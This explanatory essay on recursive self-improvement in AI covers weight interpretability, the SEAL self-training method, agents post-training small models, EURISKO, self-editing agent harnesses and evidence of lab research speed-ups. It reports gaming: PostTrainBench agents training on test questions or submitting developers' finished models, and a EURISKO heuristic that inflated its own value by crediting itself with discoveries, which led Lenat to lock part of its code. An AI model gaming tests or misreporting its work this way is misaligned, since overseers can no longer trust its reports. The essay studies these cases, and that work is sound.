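A large model couldn't even read all of its own weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, printed the weights of small networks as text for Claude to read, and even the most compact format took 2.6 tokens per weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would fill 2.6 million context windows of a million tokens each. One reading would cost about $10 million at $4 per million tokens and take a single copy 25 to 45 years at the reading speeds of current models. A model can skip most of that reading by writing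 programs that search the weights, but then it has to know what to search for.

### What can anyone find in the weights?

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, have made some progress here. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a small language model's weights into pieces that each do one small job. They rewrote each table of weights W as a sum,

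W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one pattern (v) in the incoming numbers and adds another pattern (u) to the outgoing numbers, in proportion to how strongly v is present. A program searches for a split in which each input needs only a few of the pieces. It checks that the others are idle by removing them in the combinations that most damage the model's output.

Many of the pieces have functions that a person can describe. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues traced how groups of them close brackets and choose between "his" and "her". They then rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions, and the results were predictable. They call this a proof of concept. Their model had 67 million weights, and a model with a trillion has about 15,000 times as many. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, have since used a related method on Qwen-3-8B,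 which has 8 billion weights.

Researchers can already trace a behaviour to particular weights if they know which behaviour to look for. But according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), none of the methods that start from a behaviour gives a full account of what a model contains. An AI trying to improve itself would need something closer to a full account, because it wouldn't know in advance where its weaknesses came from.

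In 2026, AI models also began to read and repair the weights of neural networks. Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked what the networks did and how to fix them. Kundu repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and stricter controls. In his most striking result, Claude's edits raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on 500 mathematics problems from 6.7% to 58.1%. Claude could run the model on 50 batches of 64 practice problems but could not train it in the ordinary way.

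Both editors seem to have removed a fault that was hiding a skill the model already had, and probably taught it no new mathematics. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat itself until it runs out of room, and in Takehi and colleagues' tests 93% of its attempts ended that way. Astra traced the looping to a pattern that two of the model's layers produce, and removed it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. This raised the score from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude instead changed the last step, where the model picks the next word, by making the choice more random and adjusting the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The extra randomness alone brought the score to about 21%. No edit helped Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops.

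Claude was much less reliable at identifying what a network had learned. Kundu trained three small networks, one on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs when asked what language each had learned. In both studies, the editing model was also far more capable than the network it edited. A leading model that tried to repair itself wouldn't have that advantage.

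### Changing weights without understanding them

AI developers improve weights all the time without reading them. During training, a program measures the model's error L on some examples and then changes every weight w according to

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w.

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error would change if the weight w rose slightly, and η sets the size of the step. If raising a weight from 0.0173 would increase the error, training lowers it a little. A computer can calculate the derivatives for all the weights together, using a few times the computation needed to run the model once. Training repeats this many thousands of times without anyone having to decide what a particular weight is for.

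A model can therefore change weights indirectly, by influencing what goes into training. Developers already use models to write training examples and to grade answers, and the grades guide the training. Agents also write and run the training programs.

Some researchers have tried to build networks that can change their own weights. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber, who in 1993 described a network that received its errors as input and learned to modify some of its own weights. Such systems had to search a vast space of raw numbers, and Ren and colleagues think language models have made self-modification practical by letting systems propose changes in words.

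### SEAL, a model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL, in which a model writes the material for its own training. They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes in her own words before an exam. In the main experiment, the model had to learn facts from short passages well enough to answer questions without looking at them again. The procedure goes like this:

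1. The model reads a passage and writes several "self-edits", each a list of things that follow from the passage. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 as the longest in the country, one entry might be that every bridge there in 1931 was shorter.
2. For each self-edit, the software trains a separate copy of the model on the passage and the list. To save time, it trains only a small set of extra numbers that adjust the original weights.
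3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software picks the self-edit whose copy did best, and trains the original model to write more like it.
5. The improved model starts again with new passages.

Step 2 changes the weights to store facts, and step 4 changes them to make the model better at writing lessons. The results, for a model with 7 billion weights, are percentages of questions answered correctly:

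| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own lists, without step 4 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model learned almost nothing from reading the passage repeatedly, but the lists helped a lot. After two rounds of practice with 50 passages each, the small model wrote lessons for itself that were at least as good as GPT-4.1's.

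Zweiger and colleagues also let a smaller model choose how to train itself on visual puzzles, for instance by rotating the examples or changing the size of the training steps. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% after it practised making these choices. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a model with the right settings could solve them.

An agent that saves a note in its harness has to reread it every session. SEAL moves the note's contents into the weights, so unlike an ordinary agent, it has the ability to absorb, the last of the five measures of coupling.

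The model doesn't do this very well yet. As it went through a series of passages, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse, a common training problem called catastrophic forgetting. Testing each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 self-edits in the two rounds of practice would take four to six hours if tested one at a time. The test results also go out of date, because a self-edit that suited the old weights may not suit the new ones.

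The model also never sees the weights it is changing. Zweiger and colleagues say that putting them into its context window is infeasible, so it learns which self-edits work only from their scores. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its harness, but in SEAL it is only training data and a few settings. People chose the training method and wrote the questions used to decide which self-edit is best.

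### Agents that train other models

Today's agents can also carry out a whole training job, though usually on a model other than their own. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on post-training, the later stage of training that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small model that hasn't been post-trained, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. It has to find or write the training data, choose a method and submit the new weights.

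In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that appeared in the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% done. The agent cut the training set to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7% of the test problems. With its remaining time, the agent trained on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%, up from zero. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the agent's use of Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

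In the March 2026 results, the best agent, Opus 4.6, scored 23.2% on average across four small models and seven tests. The same models scored 7.5% before any post-training and 51.1% after post-training by their own developers. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, with no post-training, gave 18.1%, so the agents' training added fairly little beyond that. Agents did better on narrow goals. One trained Gemma-3-4B to get 89% of tool calls right, while Google's own general-purpose version got 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading the developers' finished model and submitting it.

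By November the gap had shrunk. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. The version produced by an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5%, against 4.5% for the untreated model and 44.8% for the developers' version. The agent closed about 79% of the gap, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6 in the earlier, broader test. Its version still scored far below the developers' on creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%).

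Agents are also improving the training procedure. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs in which 18 models tried to improve a small language model's optimiser, the rule that adjusts its weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 got 81.7% of the way to the human record in just under nine days. Opus 4.8 got 39.4% of the way and GPT-5.5 got 8.1%.

Building Mirendil-Base, a model for writing code, seems to be the largest job so far that agents have mostly done themselves. According to *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026), one researcher and a group of AI agents built it from an empty code repository in three and a half months. The agents did more than 99% of the coding, experiments and debugging. The researcher set the direction, checked results and stepped in at key moments. On code from seven projects outside its training data, Mirendil-Base ranked second among the models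 compared, behind Kimi K3. The team says the process is not a fully autonomous loop of self-improvement.

The researcher's share of the work may take few hours and still be hard to replace. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They had poor judgement about what was worth publishing and were bad at backing out of dead ends.

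### Does training a successor count as changing oneself?

When Opus 4.5 trained Gemma, Opus's own weights stayed the same, and it was no better at training models afterwards. Gemma improved but was still far too weak to train anything. For each round of training to improve the next, the new model has to take over the job and do it better than the old one, and none of the PostTrainBench runs came near that. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a step in that direction, in which agents practise on a large supply of training jobs so that skill at training models ends up in a model's own weights.

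Each generation of AI could improve the next without any system changing itself, so whether a successor that takes over counts as the same AI matters little to whether improvements compound. But it does matter to the claim that AI systems are closely coupled to their tools. An agent that trains a successor works through files, commands and test scores, as a human engineer does, and doesn't itself improve. It may also have reason to hesitate because the successor could have different goals, a concern that a programmer improving a slow search tool doesn't have.

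SEAL is closer to a model changing itself, because the same model writes the lesson and learns from it. Zweiger and colleagues note, though, that a separate teacher could write the lessons.

### Can a mind improve by reading its own design?

In *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, Benzon asks how a self-improving AI would work out what code to write. He suspects that people imagine it looking at itself from outside, as a programmer looks at a program. Most of the argument comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers to the question he published. Weights have no variable names or visible intentions, so seeing them wouldn't let a model view itself the way a programmer views a program. Brains can't view themselves that way either. They improve by learning, which adjusts their connections through experience. People have gone further by inventing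 writing, arithmetic and computers, without examining their own neurons.

Claude also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, to argue that a system can never fully understand itself from within. This part of the argument is weak, because an AI doesn't need to prove everything about itself to find one change that helps. SICA wrote itself a better editing tool without needing proofs. An AI can also study a copy of its weights, which is outside it like any other file.

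The point about learning is much stronger, but it doesn't obviously count against self-improvement, because an engineer can improve a training process without understanding the weights it produces. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, a company that develops coding models, improved its recipe for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less computation, and did not need to read DeepSeek's weights or its own to do so. An AI that found such a recipe could use it to train a better successor, even if it knew as little about its own weights as Benzon supposes.

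In Yudkowsky's terms, training does for a language model what natural selection did for the human brain. Unlike natural selection, training is a program that an agent can read and edit, and a run takes months at most. So an AI may have direct access to the process that builds its mind even if it can't understand the mind itself. Without that understanding, it can't make the quick, precise change that Yudkowsky described, in which an AI swaps one memory algorithm for another. It has to guess at a change to the training recipe, pay for a training run and see what results.

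### Replacing parts of a network with code

Some people think an AI could gradually make its mind readable by finding circuits in its own network that do something simple, such as switching on when any of several signals is present, and replacing each with a few lines of ordinary code. The code would run faster, and the AI could inspect and improve it like any other program. If a replacement broke something, the AI would restore the backup.

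The bracket-closing circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues found would be an obvious candidate for replacement with code, since a short program can match brackets perfectly. The IGC researchers built a calculator into a language model, which shows that code and a network can work together, although they added a part rather than replacing one. The main difficulty is that the same weights often contribute to several jobs, so removing a circuit may damage something unrelated. Nobody seems to have tried replacing a circuit with code in a leading model.

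The gain in speed might also be modest. If simple circuits account for 5% of a model's computation, replacing them all with code that takes no time would make the model only about 5% faster. The parts that matter most for inventing better tools are presumably among the most complex, so they would be the last that anyone could rewrite as code.

### What does a change cost?

An agent can rewrite a line of its harness in seconds, but it then has to test the result, which usually takes more time and compute than the edit. The table compares a round of harness editing, including its tests, with several kinds of training.

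| Change | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One round of SICA editing its own harness | $470 |
| An agent post-training a small model for up to ten hours (Opus 4.6 in PostTrainBench) | $45–60 |
| Pretraining Puro-2B, with 2 billion weights | Under $6,900 |
| Pretraining SmolLM3-3B | Over $700,000 |
| Pretraining Llama-3.2-3B | Over $1.5 million |
| Pretraining Mirendil-Base | Under $10 million |
| Pretraining a model as good as Magic's best with DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe | Over $100 million |

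The figures for the three small models that developers pretrained come from *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026), a report on training models with gaming graphics cards. The PostTrainBench figure covers both the processor rental and the agent's use of Opus 4.6.

Changing weights is therefore not always more expensive than changing code. Post-training a small model costs less than one of SICA's rounds, and SEAL can test a lesson in under a minute. But when an AI tries to replace a model as capable as itself, changing weights takes far more money and time than changing code. For $10 million, SICA could run about 21,000 rounds. Mirendil's project took three and a half months, while one of SICA's improvement steps took up to an hour, plus testing. An AI that can afford only a few full training runs a year has to choose its experiments carefully and try most ideas on small models first, even though a recipe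 that works on them may fail at full size.

Once a training run succeeds, copying the new weights takes almost no time or compute. Every copy of the model gets the new skill, in whatever harness it runs, without using any of its context window for instructions.

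## Do better tools lead to still better tools?

Whether an AI system rewrites its harness or helps train a successor, the argument for self-improving AI also depends on its fifth premise, that each gain leads to another large enough to keep the process going. One successful round isn't enough to establish this, because if the feedback factor k is below 1, even a very large first gain leads only to smaller and smaller ones. The useful evidence comes from systems that ran for many rounds. The best-known early one is EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program, which improved its own rules for a while and then stopped.

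### EURISKO's rules for finding rules

Lenat built EURISKO because his earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician), had mostly stopped finding good ideas. AM started with 115 ideas about sets (collections of objects) and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how AM got from combining sets to addition, then to multiplication, divisors and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, it began to produce junk, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

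Lenat thought the trouble was that AM's heuristics dealt with sets, while AM was by then working on arithmetic. He therefore stored EURISKO's heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so the program could experiment on them too. For instance, one heuristic advised generalising anything that had worked many times, and the program could apply it to one of its own heuristics.

For years this almost always produced useless rules. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, explains that AM had done better because it made small changes to short definitions in the programming language Lisp, and the result often described another sensible mathematical idea. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gave a list of lists. But a heuristic could fill more than a page of code, and a small change to code that long usually breaks it. Lenat split the heuristics into many small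 labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the changes started to produce useful heuristics again. EURISKO also learned to add its own labels, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. Two hundred were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful new rule about sets or numbers. It did much better at the war game Traveller, where it spent 1,300 hours designing fleets and fighting simulated battles. Its first fleet had about 20 large ships, much like its opponents' fleets, and its final one had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. When the organisers changed the rules for the next year's tournament, most of the general heuristics still worked and EURISKO won again, so the improvements carried over to a new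 problem.

But EURISKO had Lenat's help. Each morning he read the results of the night's run, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%.

Access to its own code helped EURISKO less than one might expect. It could edit the code that controlled it, but Lenat says its attempts always caused bugs because it had too little knowledge of programming. One new heuristic rose almost to the maximum value by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any valuable idea. Since the heuristics could rewrite any safeguard, Lenat finally blocked them from editing a small part of the code. People who build self-editing agents today similarly keep the agents from editing the tests.

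EURISKO and AM became standard examples of what some AI researchers called the bootstrap fallacy, the mistake of expecting a machine to improve itself without limit. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) accepts that every such program so far had stalled, but doubts that all of them must. He argues that evolution also searches among small changes, and everything it builds enlarges the space of further changes, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. He finds the example of science even more persuasive. Individual scientists reach limits, but the scientific community doesn't seem to, and a machine as capable as a person could presumably imitate a whole community. This is a good reason to reject a general proof of impossibility, but it is weak evidence that any particular program will keep improving, since a scientific community has many members, new data and a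 constant supply of new problems.

### Does a better agent have better descendants?

Today's self-editing agents have far more programming knowledge than EURISKO had. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a family tree of agents and usually builds on those with high scores. It relies on the assumption, stated in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, that a coding agent's self-improvement is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. This assumption makes the fifth premise look easy to satisfy.

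In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) checked this using finished family trees of agents. For each agent, they found the highest score that any of its descendants reached. They then calculated the correlation between the agents' own scores and these highest scores, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

| What predicts the best descendant | 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
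|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Results of the agent's whole family, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.44 means that an agent's score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how good its best descendant is. Noise probably weakens the correlation somewhat, because each score comes from a limited number of tests. Agents with many descendants also have more chances to produce a good one. Still, an agent that solves more problems evidently isn't reliably better at producing improved versions of itself.

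The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses which agent to build on by combining the test results of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of its 20 tests and its descendants pass 18 of 50, while agent B passes 10 of 20 and its descendants pass 32 of 50. A scores better on its own, but with descendants included, A has passed 30 of 70 (43%) and B has passed 42 of 70 (60%), so the system will usually build on B. It also tests agents one problem at a time, so it can stop testing poor ones early.

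After 800 tests, the best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 problems, up from 40.0% at the start. The Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%, two problems fewer, and SICA solved 50.0%. The saving in time is more convincing, at 517 processor-hours instead of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 problems, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 problems that the agents had never seen, the same agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the agent it started from and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a harness designed by people.

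In these runs, GPT-5 wrote the changes and the weaker GPT-5 mini attempted the problems. The ability to make improvements therefore depended partly on GPT-5's skill, which changes to the harness don't affect.

### Learning more from each failure

A self-improving system can also gain more from each round by diagnosing its failures better. Earlier systems usually gave the agent a record of one failed attempt and asked for a change. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent compare two records. Comparing the same agent's attempts at two different tasks helps to separate a lasting weakness from a chance failure. When agents from different branches of the family attempt the same task, the one that failed can learn from what the other did differently.

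Suppose a task depends on ten features of the harness, one of which is faulty. An agent that sees a single failure and picks a feature at random has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right one. If the same fault also made a second task fail, and the two tasks share only three features, the chance rises to 1 in 3. The system has to run these tests anyway, so comparing their records requires no extra tests.

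Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, went from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot as its harness evolved, with its weights unchanged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% in the harness that had evolved for Qwen. Since a harness can improve a fixed model that much, we can't predict how well a system will perform from its weights alone.

Liu and colleagues also describe the process with a mathematical model, and its assumptions affect how far we should extrapolate. A harness has L features, d of which are faulty, and a task succeeds only if all m features it needs are right. The chance of success is

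P = ((L − d)/L)^m.

If a harness has 100 features and each task needs three, it succeeds 51% of the time with 20 faults and 94% of the time with two. These invented numbers come close to Qwen's actual scores. But the model assumes that one best program exists and that improvement means getting closer to it. The system therefore improves quickly and has to stop once the agent has repaired the last two faults.

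### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

A loop that keeps testing itself on the same tasks may learn tricks that work only on those tasks. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, measured how much of the gain carries over to other tasks. They let a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 evolve on 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark, then tested it unchanged on three other sets of office work.

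| Harness | Score on the practice tasks | Average score on the other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Evolved without restraints | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Evolved with RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestrained harness did best on its own tasks, used more than twice as many tokens as the original, and was hardly any better on the other benchmarks. RRSI restrains the loop at several points. It allows fewer changes per round as the run goes on, so that the system can tell which change made the difference. Opus 4.8, acting as a critic, reads each proposal and rejects any that mention particular tasks or answers. Before the run, Xia and colleagues test the unchanged harness several times to find out how much its score varies by luck, and a new version must not fall further than this below the best score so far. If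 a version gains more than luck would explain, its extra cost must also satisfy

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS,

where ΔS is the gain in score, ΔC is the proportional increase in tokens, and β₀ and β₁ are constants. The system also marks for deletion any part that has stopped helping.

In programming, even with these restraints, gains were much larger on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. A harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench, which had been used to improve it, and 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. With Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points. The largest gain on any unfamiliar benchmark was 4.7 points, on JobBench, a set of workplace tasks.

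Rewriting a harness is unlike solving a legal or terminal task, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide to how much one round of changes helps the next. Xia and colleagues don't test this directly, because they measure how well a model does tasks in the evolved harness, not how well it proposes further changes while using it.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *ModularRSI* (2026), scores rose fairly steadily from one generation to the next, and harnesses that evolved on terminal tasks also did better at fixing bugs, and vice versa. *The Trinity* (2026) describes four rounds of improvement across dozens of benchmarks. The first round gave the largest gain, and the next three together added 9.4 points on the training benchmarks and 6.4 on unseen ones, or roughly three and two points per round, respectively. Improvement continued but slowed, as it would with a k below 1,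 though four rounds are too few to say where it would end. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), which uses games to test how far gains spread beyond the training conditions, found that existing methods were inconsistent.

### Why must the gains shrink?

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, its gains must eventually shrink to zero. Let V₀ be the quality of its work at the start, ηₜ the gain in round t, and B the highest quality that it can reach. After any number of rounds T,

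V₀ + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ B,

so η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ B − V₀.

The gains can never add up to more than the gap between the agent's starting point and the ceiling. If the agent starts at 0.4 and the ceiling is 1, at most 60 rounds can bring a gain of 0.01 or more, and at most 600 can bring 0.001 or more. Only a finite number of rounds can reach any given size of gain, so the gains must approach zero.

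The proof is sound, but it relies on a ceiling. Every benchmark has one, because no agent can pass more than 100% of the tests. Every self-improving agent will therefore level off on every benchmark, including an agent whose general ability is growing quickly. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended goal might have no maximum. The proof also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is or how quickly an agent reaches it.

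They next compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the harness, which they call the scaffold, to his workshop. Better tools let the same hands do more without making them more skilful. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program separately and keep it for later rounds. It can then attempt repairs that it previously had no way to check, although its weights are the same. A system with fixed weights could therefore improve faster for a while than one would expect from its earlier record.

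This part depends on two assumptions that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state. The first is that rewriting the harness can enlarge the set of reachable changes. The second is that, for any given weights, quality has an upper limit that no harness the model can build will exceed. If both are true, only a change to the weights or the model's design can raise that limit. A proof checker has confirmed the algebra, but it can't confirm the assumptions.

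The first assumption seems safe, since Lin and Xu proved that a tool can make otherwise hopeless problems solvable. The second is harder to judge. The ceiling may be far above where a system starts, as Qwen's rise from 50.8% to 93.3% suggests. It may also depend on what the tools can access. A harness that can call a stronger model, or train one, is no longer limited by the weights it started with, though some of the gain then comes from different weights as well as better tools.

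Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested real agents by giving two Claude models up to four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems, for a total of 1,650 runs. Over the three later rounds, the average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 with Sonnet, the stronger model, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 with Haiku. This resembles the decline in the proof, but some decline would have occurred anyway, because problems the agent had already solved added zeros to the average and the remaining ones were harder.

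Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also looked at 401 sessions of programming with AI at a software company. In 70% of the sessions where the programmer saved changes more than once, the amount of changed code shrank over time. They found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. Each set of changes was typically about 0.77 times the size of the previous one with AI, and 0.86 times without. Programmers make large changes first and then polish, whether or not they have reached any limit. The researchers therefore say that their data show current practice levelling off but can't show why.

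They propose an experiment that might settle the question, though they haven't run it. The experimenters would keep the model fixed and add abilities one at a time, first running tests, then searching code, and finally writing tools and keeping them. If each addition let the agent solve problems that it couldn't solve before in any number of attempts, the set of reachable changes would have grown.

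Running many copies of a model doesn't seem to be an easy way around the ceiling. Choosing the best answer from several agents can't beat what the best of them could reach with enough time. A majority vote could, but only if the agents fail on different problems. In a pool of 30 agents that all used models from one company, most failed on 23 of the 55 problems. Sotala's idea of testing changes on thousands of copies would have the same problem wherever the copies failed in the same way.

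### Are the AI companies speeding up?

The companies that build the leading models change their tools, models, computing power and staff at the same time. The fixed-weight ceiling therefore doesn't apply to them, but it's also hard to say what caused any gain.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

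People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to an earlier OpenAI post cited in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. According to the same post, agents worked 3.1 workdays for every eight hours a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure counts the combined running time of all the agents, about 25 hours, and not how much research they finished. OpenAI warned that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", according to Gear Live (2026).

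Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's index of its models' capabilities had risen steadily, and it attributed one above-trend model to more computing power and investment. A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

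The strongest evidence of a speed-up concerns Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail.

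The speed-up formula gives a rough idea of what these figures could mean. The table applies it to four values of f, the share of the work that AI can speed up, assuming agents do this share either ten times as fast or instantly.

| Illustrative case | f | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI handles the 12% of code changes that need no person at Google DeepMind, and nothing else | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
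| AI handles 46% of tasks, and such tasks are half of the work | 0.23 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| AI handles 46% of all the work | 0.46 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| Roughly what a doubling requires | 0.56 | 2.02 | 2.27 |

The values of f are guesses, because a share of tasks isn't a share of time, and code is only part of research. The formula also ignores partial help with a task, which may be considerable if people steer most of the changes. With those cautions, Google DeepMind's steady pace and Anthropic's doubled one could both be right. If AI speeds up a fairly modest share of the work, the gain is easy to miss among other causes, while doubling the pace requires AI to speed up more than half of the work.

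The table also shows why a rising share could have a bigger effect later. OpenAI's figure doubled from 23% to 46% in seven months. If those were shares of all the work, and agents did their share instantly, the speed-up would have risen from 1.30 to 1.85. Another doubling, to 92%, would raise it to 12.5. But agents presumably finish the easiest tasks first, so the second doubling should be much harder than the first.

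We can't tell from a doubled rate of improvement alone whether k is above 1. Better tools might have moved Anthropic from one steady pace to a faster one, just as a better compiler gives a programmer a lasting but one-time gain. For the process to sustain itself, the faster pace would have to produce tools that speed it up again by at least as much. METR's comparison covers two periods, and we would need several more to see whether the increases are growing or shrinking.

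### What direct access doesn't shorten

An agent that can read and edit code directly still has to wait for experiments. Suppose a researcher spends four hours writing code for a training experiment that then runs for 20 hours. An agent that writes the code in ten minutes cuts the total from 24 hours to a little over 20, a 1.19-fold speed-up. The agent could start several experiments at once, but it would still have to wait 20 hours for one to finish before using its result to design the next.

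Running many experiments at once takes computing power. If a company has 1,000 processors and each experiment needs 100 of them for a day, it can run ten experiments a day, however many ideas its agents produce. The agents use processors too, so adding agents may leave fewer for the experiments. A better method can do the same job with less computing power, and Magic's pretraining recipe is an extreme example. But the company has to run experiments to find such a recipe.

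Choosing what to try matters more when experiments are scarce. Lenat did much of this choosing for EURISKO each morning, and the agents that worked on the questions of two unpublished papers had trouble with it. According to eWeek, people at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge the results.

For changes to a harness, direct access can reduce this problem. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) built ELITE, a system that decides what to keep by reading code instead of testing agents on tasks. In each round, the agent lists weaknesses in its own program and writes a separate version to address each one. It then compares the versions, works out which ideas fit together, and combines those in a single new program. The only automatic checks are that the program runs and that its basic functions work. Performance collapsed without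 the check on the separate versions.

On 60 programming problems, ELITE's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley machines, which test their candidates, reached 86.7% and 88.3% but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. Testing evidently takes much of the time in such loops, and a model that understands code well can skip a lot of it with little loss.

This works because a capable model can often tell what a new feature will do by reading the harness's code. The effect of a change to a training recipe is harder to predict from code, since it appears only in the weights that training produces.
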